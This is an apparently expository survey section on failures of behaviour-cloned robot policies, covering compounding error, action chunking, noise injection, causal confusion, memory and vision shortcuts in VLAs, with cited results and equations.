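It would be natural to expect small errors to stay small if the physical system is forgiving. Control engineers describe this property as stability. Take two runs of the same system, with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and actions $u_t$ and $u'_t$. The strong form of stability that Simchowitz and colleagues use requires

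$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\;\le\;C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\|+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\,\|u_k-u'_k\|,\qquad \rho<1$$

so that the effect of any nudge fades by a factor of $\rho$ per step. They assume this both for the system left to itself, which engineers call open-loop stability, and for the system under the demonstrator's control, which is closed-loop stability.

They prove that even this is not enough. In some tasks, the clone's error in use is larger than the best achievable error on the demonstrations by a factor proportional to $1.05^{T}$, up to a ceiling, where $T$ is the number of steps. For 100 steps, $1.05^{T}$ is about 131. This holds for every algorithm that learns from the demonstrations alone, including inverse reinforcement learning without further practice, provided the resulting policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and adds at most a fixed kind of random noise.

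The core of the proof is a pair of worlds that look identical in the demonstrations. In both, the demonstrator corrects deviations along one line, say forwards and backwards, and never has a sideways deviation to correct. Let $a$ be the clone's reaction to going sideways, measured as sideways action per unit of deviation. If the clone copies the forward behaviour correctly, each step multiplies a sideways deviation by

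$$1.125+a\ \text{ in world A},\qquad -0.969+a\ \text{ in world B}$$

when the one adjustable number in the construction is set to 1/8. The deviation shrinks only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1. In world A that takes an $a$ below −0.125, and in world B it takes an $a$ above −0.031, so no single reaction works in both. The best compromise is about −0.078, and it lets the deviation grow by almost 5% a step in either world. The two demonstrators would have used −1.125 and 0.969, each of which removes the deviation in one step, but the recordings contain no trace of this.

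Either world would settle down if the robot did nothing, so imperfect copying is worse here than no control at all. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on such a system, random actions eventually did better than all of them. During training, the clone's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but it performed worse in use. Diffusion Policy, which turns random noise into actions much as flow matching does, did better than plain cloning, and better still when it carried out four or eight actions at a time. Such policies are usually recommended when demonstrators do a task in several different ways, but here there was only one way.

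If the system is unstable when left to itself, like a robot balancing on two legs, the factor can be $2^{T}$, or 1,024 after ten steps. No algorithm that learns only from ordinary demonstrations avoids this in the worst case, even if its policy has a memory. Simchowitz and colleagues designed these systems to be difficult, and real kitchens may not resemble them. But the theorems show that low error on the demonstrations doesn't by itself rule out exponential drift, and that engineers who want a guarantee against it have to change the form of the policy or the data.

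### Why action chunks help

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse one change of each kind in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. The change to the policy is action chunking. This seems counterproductive because it makes the robot act on old observations, and engineers normally want feedback as often as possible.

But feedback is also how a clone amplifies its own mistakes. In world A, the trouble came from the clone's reaction to being in the wrong place. During a chunk the clone can't react, so a stable system has time to let the deviation fade. Suppose that a bad reaction at the end of a chunk can multiply the deviation by at most $K$, and that the deviation then shrinks by a factor of $\rho$ per step. Roughly speaking, deviations die out from chunk to chunk if the chunk length $m$ satisfies

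$$K\rho^{m}<1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m>\frac{\log K}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

With $\rho=0.9$ and $K=10$, chunks of 22 steps are long enough. If $K$ is ten times larger, they need only another 22 steps. In the exact theorem, $K$ depends on the stability constant $C$ and on how sharply the policy can respond to a change of state, but the required length still grows with the logarithm of $K$. Once chunks are long enough, the clone's total squared deviation from the demonstrator's run is at most a constant times its squared error on the demonstrations, however long the task is.

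The theorem requires open-loop stability. It also requires that the clone's chunks would keep some simulated version of the system stable, even if the simulation is inaccurate. Many robot arms come close to meeting the first condition because the policy only chooses target positions, as π0.5 does, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on tool hang, a difficult simulated task from the robomimic collection of robot-arm benchmarks. Other researchers had said chunking helps because it copes with hidden information or with varied human styles. To rule out both explanations, Zhang and colleagues used a trained network as the demonstrator, one that saw the full state and always acted the same way in the same state. They trained clones on 100 of its successful runs to predict between 4 and 32 actions, then varied how many of those actions the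 arm carried out before the next observation.

Executing slightly longer chunks of actions before replanning greatly improved success. Predicting more actions but still replanning after each one helped much less, so the benefit came mainly from acting without feedback. The benefit eventually faded, as one would expect, since executing 32 actions meant going about a second and a half without new observations.

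As the theory predicts, the cloned policies that used chunking did very badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with no stabilising controller underneath.

The blog post *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control* describes a team's entry in the BEHAVIOR-1K Challenge, a contest in household tasks. The team's VLA at first replanned at every step and averaged its overlapping predictions, and it succeeded in about 30% of navigation tasks. When it carried out 50 actions before replanning, it succeeded in all of them. The post attributes the early failures to the policy's lack of memory, which made it keep reversing its decisions. Halfway through a doorway, it might take the door to be closed and try to open it again. Stability could also explain some of the gain, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

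### Noise during the demonstration

Executing actions in chunks does not help a robot that falls over without constant correction. For unstable systems like this, the theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues shows that changing the algorithm alone cannot solve the problem, so the demonstrations have to change. One way to change them is noise injection, which disturbs the expert during demonstrations. It goes back to DART, which Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017. DART adds noise to the expert's actions and adjusts that noise based on the clone's errors, over several rounds of collecting data and retraining.

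Zhang and colleagues study a simpler version that needs only one round. At each step the expert chooses an action, the computer adds a random push $\sigma z_t$, and the robot carries out the sum:

$$x_{t+1}=f\big(x_t,\ \pi^*(x_t)+\sigma z_t\big),\qquad\text{recorded action}=\pi^*(x_t)$$

The recordings then show the expert recovering from small disturbances. In the two-worlds example, a single sideways push would reveal whether the right reaction is −1.125 or 0.969.

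Random pushes are a useful way to explore, even though a robot can go wrong in many directions, because the pushes and a clone's own mistakes both affect the world through the robot's actions. The pushes carry the robot furthest in the directions where its mistakes would grow fastest, so the data covers the most dangerous directions best. Directions that neither the pushes nor the mistakes can reach hardly matter.

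The guarantee requires closed-loop stability under the expert, smooth dynamics and smooth policies, but not open-loop stability. If half the runs contain noise and the noise isn't too large, then

$$\text{error in use}\;\le\;\text{constant}\times\frac{T}{\sigma^{2}}\times\text{error on the demonstrations}$$

where both errors are total squared errors. This is growth in proportion to $T$, where ordinary demonstrations could leave growth of $2^{T}$.

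Two details of the recipe make a large difference. The computer has to record the action the expert intended, not the disturbed one. In HalfCheetah, training on the disturbed actions was catastrophic, while training on the intended ones improved performance. Keeping some runs free of noise also helps. If the expert moves to a point and stops there, noise nearly always leaves the robot slightly off that point, so the recordings may never show what to do at the point itself.

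Zhang and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, in runs of 300 steps. On HalfCheetah, plain cloning with enough noise matched DAgger and DART, even though both collected data in five rounds using the latest clone. On the humanoid, the multi-round methods sometimes did worse than simple noise. More noise generally helped up to a limit, and the humanoid reached that limit when the expert started falling over too often. The exact share of noisy runs mattered little once there were enough of them.

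All of these experts were networks trained by reinforcement learning, which could respond to a push within one time step. A person steering a robot arm has to notice the push first, and Zhang and colleagues accept that random noise may be unsuitable for very dexterous work. Adding a little noise to half of 50 demonstrations helped on tool hang, but noise can also interfere with chunking. A long chunk recorded under noise includes reactions to pushes that came after the chunk began, and these reactions look like random variation to the clone.

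### Recovery that nobody demonstrated

Training robots would be much cheaper if they could learn to recover from mistakes from enough ordinary data. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control* describes something like this in a robot pretrained on 22 household tasks. After a failed grasp, the robot would back away, turn and try again, and after hitting a door frame, it would change its angle and try again. According to the post, no demonstration contained these behaviours.

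Diverse data might have this effect because it covers more of the states a robot can reach by mistake. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's own runs are spread widely enough over the possible states and the expert's control is stable. A robot that has missed a cup may be in a pose that is strange for that task but common in another, so it might retry without having learned anything specific about recovery. A closed, empty gripper next to a cup looks a lot like the start of an ordinary attempt, and the usual next movement is to reach for the cup.

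Still, this is weak evidence. It is one team's impression from watching its robot, and the post doesn't say how often the robot recovered. The post reports that the model trained on many tasks had a lower validation loss on many of them than models trained on a single task, but it doesn't compare how often the two kinds of model recovered. It is also hard to be sure that none of the thousands of demonstrations included a retry. The robot's final score in the contest was 1.78%, so whatever recovery it had learned rarely got it to the end of a task. A convincing test would push robots off course by a set amount and measure how often they recovered as the number of training tasks increased.

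### Getting lost and doing the wrong task

Drift explains many robot failures, and some researchers think it also explains much of what others call causal confusion. But a drifting robot tends to end up in a different place on each run.

Compounding errors don't explain a robot that moves smoothly to the wrong object and finishes the task. OpenVLA-OFT completed nearly all the LIBERO Object tasks without an instruction, so it must have stayed close to demonstrated states almost throughout. If it fetched the usual object when asked for another, its movements would be smooth because it would still be following a path it had learned well.

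A compounding error and a wrongly inferred goal can be hard to tell apart in a single run. A small early error might carry a robot onto the path that demonstrators used for a neighbouring task, which it then completes without trouble. Repeating the run from the same start, with small disturbances, should help. If the cause was a compounding error, the robot will end up on the wrong path in only some runs, whereas a robot with the wrong goal will keep doing the same wrong task.

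None of the guarantees above rules out a wrong goal, because they all compare the clone with the demonstrator in the kinds of starting scene used in the demonstrations. The cup-shelving robot could match its demonstrator exactly in those scenes and still use the wrong shelf once someone had moved the books. If the books were in the usual place in every demonstration, adding noise would only make the robot better at getting back to that shelf after a push.

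## Causal confusion: mistaking what accompanies an action for its cause

A robot can stay on the demonstrated path for the wrong reason, and this may not show until it acts on its own. The standard example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, in which de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine imagine two identical networks learning to drive from the same recordings. Network A's images show the windscreen and the dashboard, while network B's have the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only B drives well on the road. A has learned to brake when the light is on, mistaking an effect of braking for its cause.

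Training would favour the light because relying on it can produce fewer errors than looking for pedestrians. Suppose that the camera records ten frames a second, the light lags the brake by one frame, and the driver brakes for five seconds at each stop. The rule "brake if the light is on" gets two frames wrong per stop, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it. A network that looks for pedestrians does worse if it misses a distant one in three of the 50 braking frames. But when A drives, the light is off at first, so A doesn't brake, and the light never comes on.

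A had more information than B and drove worse. De Haan and colleagues treat this as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

### Observing a variable and setting it

Statisticians distinguish between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a lawn sprinkler. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and both of these make the pavement slippery. Write $c$ for the season, $r$ for the rain, $d$ for the sprinkler's running time and $s$ for slipperiness. Then

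$$p(s\mid d)=\sum_{c,r}p(c\mid d)\,p(r\mid c)\,p(s\mid d,r),\qquad p\big(s\mid do(d)\big)=\sum_{c,r}p(c)\,p(r\mid c)\,p(s\mid d,r)$$

Seeing that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes is evidence about the season, and so about the rain, but not if you turned it on for ten minutes yourself. In that case, $p(c\mid d)$ becomes $p(c)$. The $do$ marks a causal intervention, which means setting a variable by hand.

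De Haan and colleagues describe imitation with a similar graph. The observation at time $t$ has $n$ parts, $X_1^t,\dots,X_n^t$. Some, such as a pedestrian in the road, cause the expert's action $A^t$, while the others, such as the light, are nuisance variables. The previous state and action, $Z^t=(X^{t-1},A^{t-1})$, influence all the parts. The light is on because the driver was braking a moment ago, and the pedestrian is in the road because he was there a moment ago. The light therefore correlates with braking even though it doesn't affect the driver.

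Once the policy is in control, its own actions determine $Z^t$, and the old correlation can break. De Haan and colleagues model any such change as someone setting the observation by hand. A robust policy should then match $p(A^t\mid do(X^t))$, what the expert would do if someone arranged the scene that way, rather than $p(A^t\mid X^t)$, what the expert did when the scene happened to look that way. For example, a human driver would keep driving if someone wired the brake light to stay on.

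They also prove that a learner that gets $p(A^t\mid do(X^t))$ right for every setting of the observation must have the right set of causes. Setting the observation cuts the arrows from $Z^t$, so a part of the observation can still affect the action only if it has its own arrow to the action. Two models that agree on $p(A^t\mid do(X^t))$ must therefore agree on which parts have arrows. The proof assumes that variables are independent only where the graph implies it.

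That assumption often fails in robotics, which rules out the simplest remedy, using a statistics program to find the causes in the recordings. Such a program would test whether a variable still helps to predict the action once $Z^t$, the previous state and action, is known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. The two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the action, and the nuisance variable carried 0.654. Given $Z^t$, these fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, because $Z^t$ fully determines the present state. The program would therefore find no cause for the action.

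### Tests with the previous action in view

De Haan and colleagues tested for causal confusion in MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were networks trained by reinforcement learning. Each task had an original version and a confounded version, in which the clone could also see the expert's previous action, as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the game screen.

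Clones trained without the previous action approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. Those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely, although both kinds predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. In Pong, the clone given the previous action had a lower validation loss than the one without it, but earned less reward when it played.

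The researchers had planted the misleading cue in these tests. For a more natural case, they turned to Wang and colleagues' 2019 results on driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two networks were identical except that only one received the car's recent positions.

| | Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | Distance | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
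| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |

The perplexity figures are probably logarithms, since a true perplexity can't be below 1. The network with history predicted the recordings better than the one without history but drove only about half as far. Ordinary overfitting would have made its predictions on held-out recordings worse. The collision counts vary too much between runs to add much evidence. The table also doesn't show which part of the history misled the network.

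### Searching for the right causes

If each of the $n$ parts of the observation either is or isn't a cause, there are $2^n$ possible graphs. De Haan and colleagues write each one as a list $G$ of ones and zeros, and train a single network to act under any of them:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{G}\Big[L\big(f_\phi([X\odot G,\;G]),\,A\big)\Big]$$

Here $X\odot G$ is the observation with every part that $G$ marks 0 blanked out. The network also receives $G$, which identifies the missing parts. Training repeatedly draws a new $G$ at random, so a single network in effect learns $2^n$ policies, one for each possible $G$.

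The demonstrations aren't enough to determine which of these policies to use, so the second stage gathers new information. One version uses returns, the total reward from a run.

1. Choose a graph $G$ and run the policy for a whole episode with the corresponding parts blanked out.
2. Record the return $R_G$.
3. Fit a linear formula, $R_G\approx\langle w,G\rangle+b$, to all the runs so far. Each part of the observation gets one weight in $w$.
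4. Choose the next graph with probability proportional to $\exp\langle w,G\rangle$, so that promising graphs come up more often.
5. After enough runs, keep the parts with positive weights.

The linear formula makes the search practical because only one weight per input has to be estimated. Hopper's 14 inputs allow 16,384 graphs, and the 50 inputs used for UpNDown allow about $10^{15}$.

In the other version, the robot collects states by running the mixture of policies, picks those where the policies disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. It then gives higher scores to graphs whose policies agree with the expert. This takes fewer questions than DAgger, which doesn't narrow down the states first. To reach a similar reward, DAgger needed hundreds of answers in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper.

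In MountainCar and Hopper, both searches found the true causes, and the search by returns needed only tens of episodes. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered performance somewhat. The search by returns then removed the effect of the planted symbol in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro. Asking the expert didn't work on the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with the expert doesn't reliably predict a high score.

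The method works best when each input number represents one thing, which is not the case for household images. When de Haan and colleagues rotated MountainCar's inputs so that each number mixed causes with nuisance variables, the score for the search by expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

A search by returns also resolves the confusion by using information that the demonstrations lack. The return measures success at the task, and behavioral cloning has no such measure. For a kitchen robot, someone would have to score dozens of practice runs.

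### The inertia problem

Speed is a harder cue to handle than a dashboard light because a driver needs it. A network that doesn't know the car's speed can't tell whether to accelerate or brake to reach the right speed. But a car waiting at a red light is stationary for many frames in a row, and in nearly all of them the right action is to stay put, so the network can learn to stay put whenever the car is stationary. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) call this the inertia problem: the cloned car stops too often and then has trouble starting again.

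Their remedy was to have the network also predict the car's speed from the camera image, in addition to its main task of choosing the controls. This trains the image-processing layers to detect visible signs of how fast the car should be going, such as a clear road, a bend or a green light, so the choice of controls can depend less on the speed reading. The table shows how often the simulated car reached its destination without a serious collision.

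| Traffic | Training town, without → with speed prediction | New town and weather, without → with speed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% → 97% | 66% → 90% |
| Regular | 72% → 83% | 54% → 56% |
| Dense | 28% → 42% | 13% → 24% |

The remedy helped, but Codevilla and colleagues still saw cars that failed to start moving. They trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of runs that ended with the car stationary for at least eight seconds rose with the amount of data. Most driving is uneventful, so extra hours mainly add similar examples.

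Chance also affects how a network fails. Of two networks that differed only in their random seed, one ran into other vehicles and the other stopped when nothing was in its way.

### The copycat problem

A policy that isn't given the expert's previous action can often infer it from two successive images. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues consider a driver who waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action matches the driver at every step except the switch from brake to throttle. On the road, it would never make that switch. Wen, Lin and colleagues expected this failure wherever consecutive expert actions are very similar and the observation history reveals the previous one.

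Researchers tested whether policies copy their own past actions by cloning experts in six simulated movement tasks. Each clone received the joint positions from the last two frames but not the velocities, so the earlier frame held useful information. The researchers then trained a small separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. If a clone copies its past actions, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were in all six tasks. In Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. One walking clone fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some clones of a running robot never moved.

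Wen and colleagues' remedy sets two networks against each other. An encoder $E$ compresses the history into features $e_t$, from which a decoder $F$ predicts the next action $a_t$. An adversary $D$ tries to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the same features, and training penalises the encoder when it succeeds:

$$\min_{E,F}\ \max_{D}\ \ L\big(F(e_t),a_t\big)+\lambda\, I(e_t)-\alpha\, L\big(D(e_t,a_t),\,a_{t-1}\big)$$

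The term $I(e_t)$ penalises the features for carrying more information than they need, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the two penalties. The adversary also receives the true next action, so the encoder is penalised only for keeping details of the previous action that the next one doesn't share. Otherwise, the encoder would have to erase everything about the previous action, including information that legitimately helps predict the next one.

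| Task | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 2428 |

Judged by reward, history did more good than harm in five of the six tasks, even with plain cloning, though the clones failed to use much of it. Prediction error was again a poor guide to reward. In Hopper, the adversary alone raised the error on the next action about tenfold, from 0.00089 to 0.00948, while more than doubling the reward. Wen and colleagues found little improvement when policies worked from images, as most robots do.

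### Cues in the picture

Masking the dashboard is easy once someone has identified it as the problem. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) presents OREO, a method for cases where nobody has identified what is misleading the policy. In its motivating example, a Pong policy relied on the game's score display, even though the researchers had not added any symbol to the screen. The policy played poorly when they hid the score, whereas a policy trained without the score played well whether or not it was visible.

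OREO first trains a network to represent each patch of an image with one of 512 visual codes. Patches that show similar things, such as the paddles, tend to get the same code or similar ones. During policy training, OREO drops each code with probability one half and blanks out every patch that has it. Whole objects therefore disappear at random, so the policy can't depend too heavily on any one of them.

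The researchers tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human 100%, the mean score rose from 73.2% with plain cloning to 105.6% with OREO. The median rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%, so a few games account for much of the gain, and in Asterix OREO did worse than plain cloning. In a driving simulator, the success rate rose from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn and from 18% to 30% on routes with moving obstacles. OREO needs no practice runs. It spreads the policy's reliance over all objects instead of identifying which ones matter, so an irrelevant object can still affect the robot, though less than with plain cloning.

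Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning*, found a similar weakness in robot arms. They trained ACT, a policy that predicts short sequences of actions, to pick up a red cube with one simulated arm and pass it to the other. In every demonstration, six irrelevant cubes lay in the same places on the table. When they removed those cubes, success fell from 89% to 23%. The arm still touched the red cube in 87% of runs but lifted it in only 54%.

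They then adapted the search over graphs to ACT's 153,600 image features, which raised success on the cleared table to 82%, compared with 48% for a random choice of features. Varying the irrelevant cubes in the demonstrations worked at least as well, with 91% success when the demonstrations were equally likely to contain any number of them from one to six.

This probably isn't causal confusion, though. An object that looks the same in every demonstration can't be correlated with the action, except when a moving arm covers it. The image features may simply have been unlike any in training. Another of Chen and colleagues' results supports this explanation. When they varied the colours and positions of the irrelevant cubes in training but always used six, success on the cleared table was only 34%. Varying the cubes should have broken any link between a particular cube and the action, but the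 training data still included no nearly empty tables.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a clearer example from current VLAs. In a task of packing a fast-food order, every training episode began with two burgers on the table, and the operator always packed one first. The models learned to treat one remaining burger as the cue to pack the fries, but the operator had moved on to the fries because a burger was already in the order. A robot without memory has few other cues, since one image can't show how many burgers there were at the start.

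### Memory in current policies

Giving the robot a memory might solve the burger problem, but it also brings back the risk of copying. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most high-performing robot policies still use only the current observation, because adding history has often made policies worse. Such a policy can't count the spoonfuls of sugar already added to a coffee, because the sugar dissolves.

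Newer policies can copy their past actions too much or depend on them too little. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied the predictability test to such policies in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*. Policies trained to output a single best action still repeated their previous actions more than the experts did. But diffusion policies' actions depended on the previous ones 10 to 100 times less than the experts' did, even though these policies could see a long history.

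Torne and colleagues therefore trained the policy to reconstruct its past actions as well as predict future ones, which is nearly the reverse of Wen and colleagues' remedy. At run time, the policy can also generate several action sequences and choose the one whose reconstructed past best matches what the robot did. Across six simulated and four real tasks, the method roughly tripled the success of diffusion policies with long histories. Whether training should weaken or strengthen a policy's tie to its past actions seems to depend on how the policy generates actions.

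Sobol Mark and colleagues found that plain history fails less badly than it used to, and they attribute part of the improvement to action chunks. In one of their tasks, the robot entered a seven-digit password on buttons that changed places in every run, so it had to remember how many digits it had already entered. They tested how well the policy's internal features encoded that number. The error was 7.2 times as high on the policy's own runs as on demonstrations when the policy had learned to predict 10 actions at a time, but only 2.9 times as high when it had learned to predict 50. A policy trained to predict 50 actions kept much of its advantage even when it carried out only 10 before taking a new observation. In the tool-hang experiments in the previous section, by contrast, the benefit came mainly from carrying out longer chunks.

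Sobol Mark and colleagues also added a training loss for stating how many buttons the policy had pressed so far, which was exactly what it needed to remember. The policy got better at tracking the count in new demonstrations, but on its own runs its accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and its success rate from 56% to 19%. It had apparently learned to infer the count from cues that were reliable only in smooth, expert runs. They conclude that the main problem is coverage, because there are far more possible histories than anyone can demonstrate. For example, a robot that misses the sugar with its spoon twice has a history unlike any in the data.

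One method, BPP, shortens the history given to the policy so that its inputs in use resemble those it was trained on. A vision-language model picks out the key moments, such as sugar landing in the coffee, and the policy receives only those frames, so failed scoops don't appear in its input. In four real-world tasks, BPP's success rate was 70% higher than that of the best alternative. But a person has to specify what counts as a key moment for each task, and therefore supplies much of the knowledge about causes.

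Other recent designs also filter the past. The model in *Memory as Plans* (2026) keeps a short record of each completed step, containing its instruction and a fixed number of frames. *ActMem* (2026) argues that most robot memory systems feed the past to the action-producing part of the network as observations, so that part must infer what they imply for the next step. Its model reasons about the history separately and passes on the result. *MemBodied* (2026) stores each action chunk with the image that followed it, so the robot has a record of what its actions led to. The predictability test would be worth running on this design, because it also makes past actions very easy to recover, which is one of the two conditions for copying.

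### Is the problem causal at all?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that causal confusion is really just distribution shift. Their argument runs:

1. The previous state and action would confound the clone only if they were hidden from it, and in de Haan and colleagues' experiments every variable was visible.
2. When nothing is hidden, $p(A\mid do(X))$ equals $p(A\mid X)$, so observing the expert answers the same question as an experiment would.
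3. Cloning therefore recovers the expert's policy, given unlimited data that covers every state and a network able to represent that policy.
4. When a clone fails, the cause must be too little data or too limited a network, and feedback makes the damage worse. One mistaken touch of the brake changes the next input, which then calls for more braking.

They add that depending on past actions is often necessary for smooth control, so a policy that uses them isn't necessarily confused.

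They cloned experts in seven standard control tasks from 25 demonstrations each, and plain cloning usually came close to the expert. It scored −107.8 in MountainCar against the expert's −99.6, and 3258 in Hopper against the expert's 3554. They also say they got reasonable results when they used better optimisation and different networks to repeat experiments in which de Haan and colleagues and others had reported weak cloning.

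Their remedy follows from their diagnosis. It runs the clone in a simulator to see which states it reaches, then gives the demonstrations from those states more weight:

$$\text{weight}(s)=\frac{\rho_{\text{clone}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where $\rho$ is how often each of them visits state $s$. If this ratio never exceeds $C$, plain cloning can lose up to $TCu\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the cost of one slip, as in the previous section. Perfect reweighting removes the factor $C$. If the clone reaches states that the expert never visited, the ratio is infinite, and Spencer and colleagues agree that the clone may need fresh answers from the expert.

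The best reply to this argument is that observing the expert is as good as an experiment only for scenes that the recordings contain. In the brake-light example, the light is on while the road is clear for just one frame per stop, so a good driver provides very little evidence that the light doesn't matter. Spencer and colleagues' logic still holds, but their condition of "enough data" is hard to meet. Sobol Mark and colleagues' result supports Spencer and colleagues' emphasis on coverage, since training the network to represent the right variable didn't help while the data still covered the histories poorly.

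They also accept an exception for hidden causes. Suppose the driver can see a pedestrian whom a parked van hides from the camera. The brake light is then the clone's best clue that there is a reason to brake, and unlimited data would only confirm this. People who operate robots often know things that the cameras don't show, and Codevilla and colleagues' expert was a program that knew the position of every car and pedestrian in the simulator. Inertia failures might therefore have increased with more data because of hidden causes, repetitive data or the limits of the network, so the increase doesn't refute Spencer and colleagues.

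*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes another exception. A small network learns to correct a robot's base policy, and its training target is the operator's action minus the base action. The base action is also one of the network's inputs, so the network can reproduce that part of the target exactly by copying the input, and no amount of extra data makes this shortcut less accurate.

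Spencer and colleagues seem to me to have the better argument when the robot sees everything the expert acts on. For most real robots, though, the exception for hidden causes may matter more than the general claim.

An experiment could distinguish the two accounts, but it would have to vary both the amount of data and what the expert knows. One expert could drive in a simulator using only the clone's camera view, while another could also see the pedestrians behind parked vans. Researchers would clone each expert from increasing numbers of demonstrations, with networks of several sizes, and measure how much each clone's actions change when the light is painted on or off in held-out images. Testing only clones with limited data wouldn't be enough, because the light should affect their actions under either account.

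| As demonstrations increase, the light's effect | Account it would support |
|---|---|
| Fades with the camera-only expert but persists with the better-informed one | Distribution shift, with hidden causes as the exception |
| Fades with both experts | Distribution shift, with hidden causes mattering little in this task |
| Persists with both experts, even in larger networks | Causal misidentification that more data doesn't cure |

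Each combination would need to be trained with several random seeds, because Codevilla and colleagues' networks could differ from one seed to another as much in how readily they stopped as in how often they crashed.

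## Guessing the task from the scene instead of the instruction

A robot can infer its task from the look of a scene instead of from the user's instruction. Suppose every recording of a certain table shows someone putting the ketchup in a basket. A policy trained on those recordings can learn to fetch the ketchup whenever it sees that table, whatever the user asks for. Roboticists call this a vision shortcut. The robot often carries out the unwanted task from start to finish, so this can be a clear case of a wrong goal.

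### Why ignoring the instruction costs so little

A policy that doesn't use its instructions can do almost as well in training as one that does. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* using entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

Write $v$ for the image, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action. $H(\ell\mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image, and it is zero if each scene only ever comes with one instruction. With a log-likelihood loss, the lowest loss a policy can reach is $H(a\mid v,\ell)$ if it uses both inputs and $H(a\mid v)$ if it only looks. The gap between them is the conditional mutual information $I(a;\ell\mid v)$, which is how much the instruction reveals about the action to someone who has already seen the image. Mutual information is symmetric, so the gap is also how much the action reveals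 about the instruction:

$$I(a;\ell\mid v)=H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)=H(\ell\mid v)-H(\ell\mid v,a)\;\le\;H(\ell\mid v)$$

The last step holds because $H(\ell\mid v,a)$ can't be negative, so the action can't reveal more about the instruction than was still unknown given the scene.

Suppose that a scene comes with one instruction 95% of the time and another 5% of the time. Then

$$H(\ell\mid v)=-0.95\log_2 0.95-0.05\log_2 0.05\approx 0.29\text{ bits}$$

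so a policy that only looks gives up at most 0.29 bits per prediction, on average. The cost is very uneven, though. If the two tasks need clearly different movements, the best such policy gives the usual movement a probability of 95%. It loses 0.07 bits when the user asks for the usual task and 4.3 bits when the user asks for the rare one, which it would then carry out about one time in twenty.

Flow matching minimises a squared error instead, but the argument is similar. If the action chunks for the two tasks are a distance $d$ apart, ignoring the instruction adds at most $0.95\times0.05\times d^2$ to the loss, or under 5% of the squared distance.

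The instruction also matters for only a small part of each run. Once the arm is halfway to the drawer, the image shows which task is under way. Xu and colleagues note that recordings of different tasks rarely contain similar frames. In LIBERO Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, the image alone leaves about 3.3 bits of uncertainty over which task it is in the first frame, but this should soon fall close to zero.

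Still, π0.5 does well in Goal when it has the instruction, so a policy can learn to read instructions that matter only briefly. The bound shows that the shortcut adds little to the loss, but not that training has to produce a policy that takes it. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same bound and argues that, when the instruction can be inferred from the scene, the model can't learn any further link between instruction and action. This seems too strong, because the loss is then the same for a policy that reads the instruction and one that doesn't, and something else, such as pretraining, can determine which one training produces.

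Lian and colleagues also tested how well VLAs could infer the task from the scene alone, by training them without instructions. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, a model trained this way succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for a normal one. In LIBERO, it scored between 86.0% and 99.6% on three of the suites but only 9.8% on Goal. On BridgeData V2 and Fractal, two more varied collections of real-robot recordings, its action loss was 0.13, against 0.08 for the normal model. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, but the first is about 60% higher, which suggests that the instructions did carry useful information there. Because these models never received instructions, the experiments show only that the shortcut was available, not that models given instructions take it.

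### What robots do when the instruction changes

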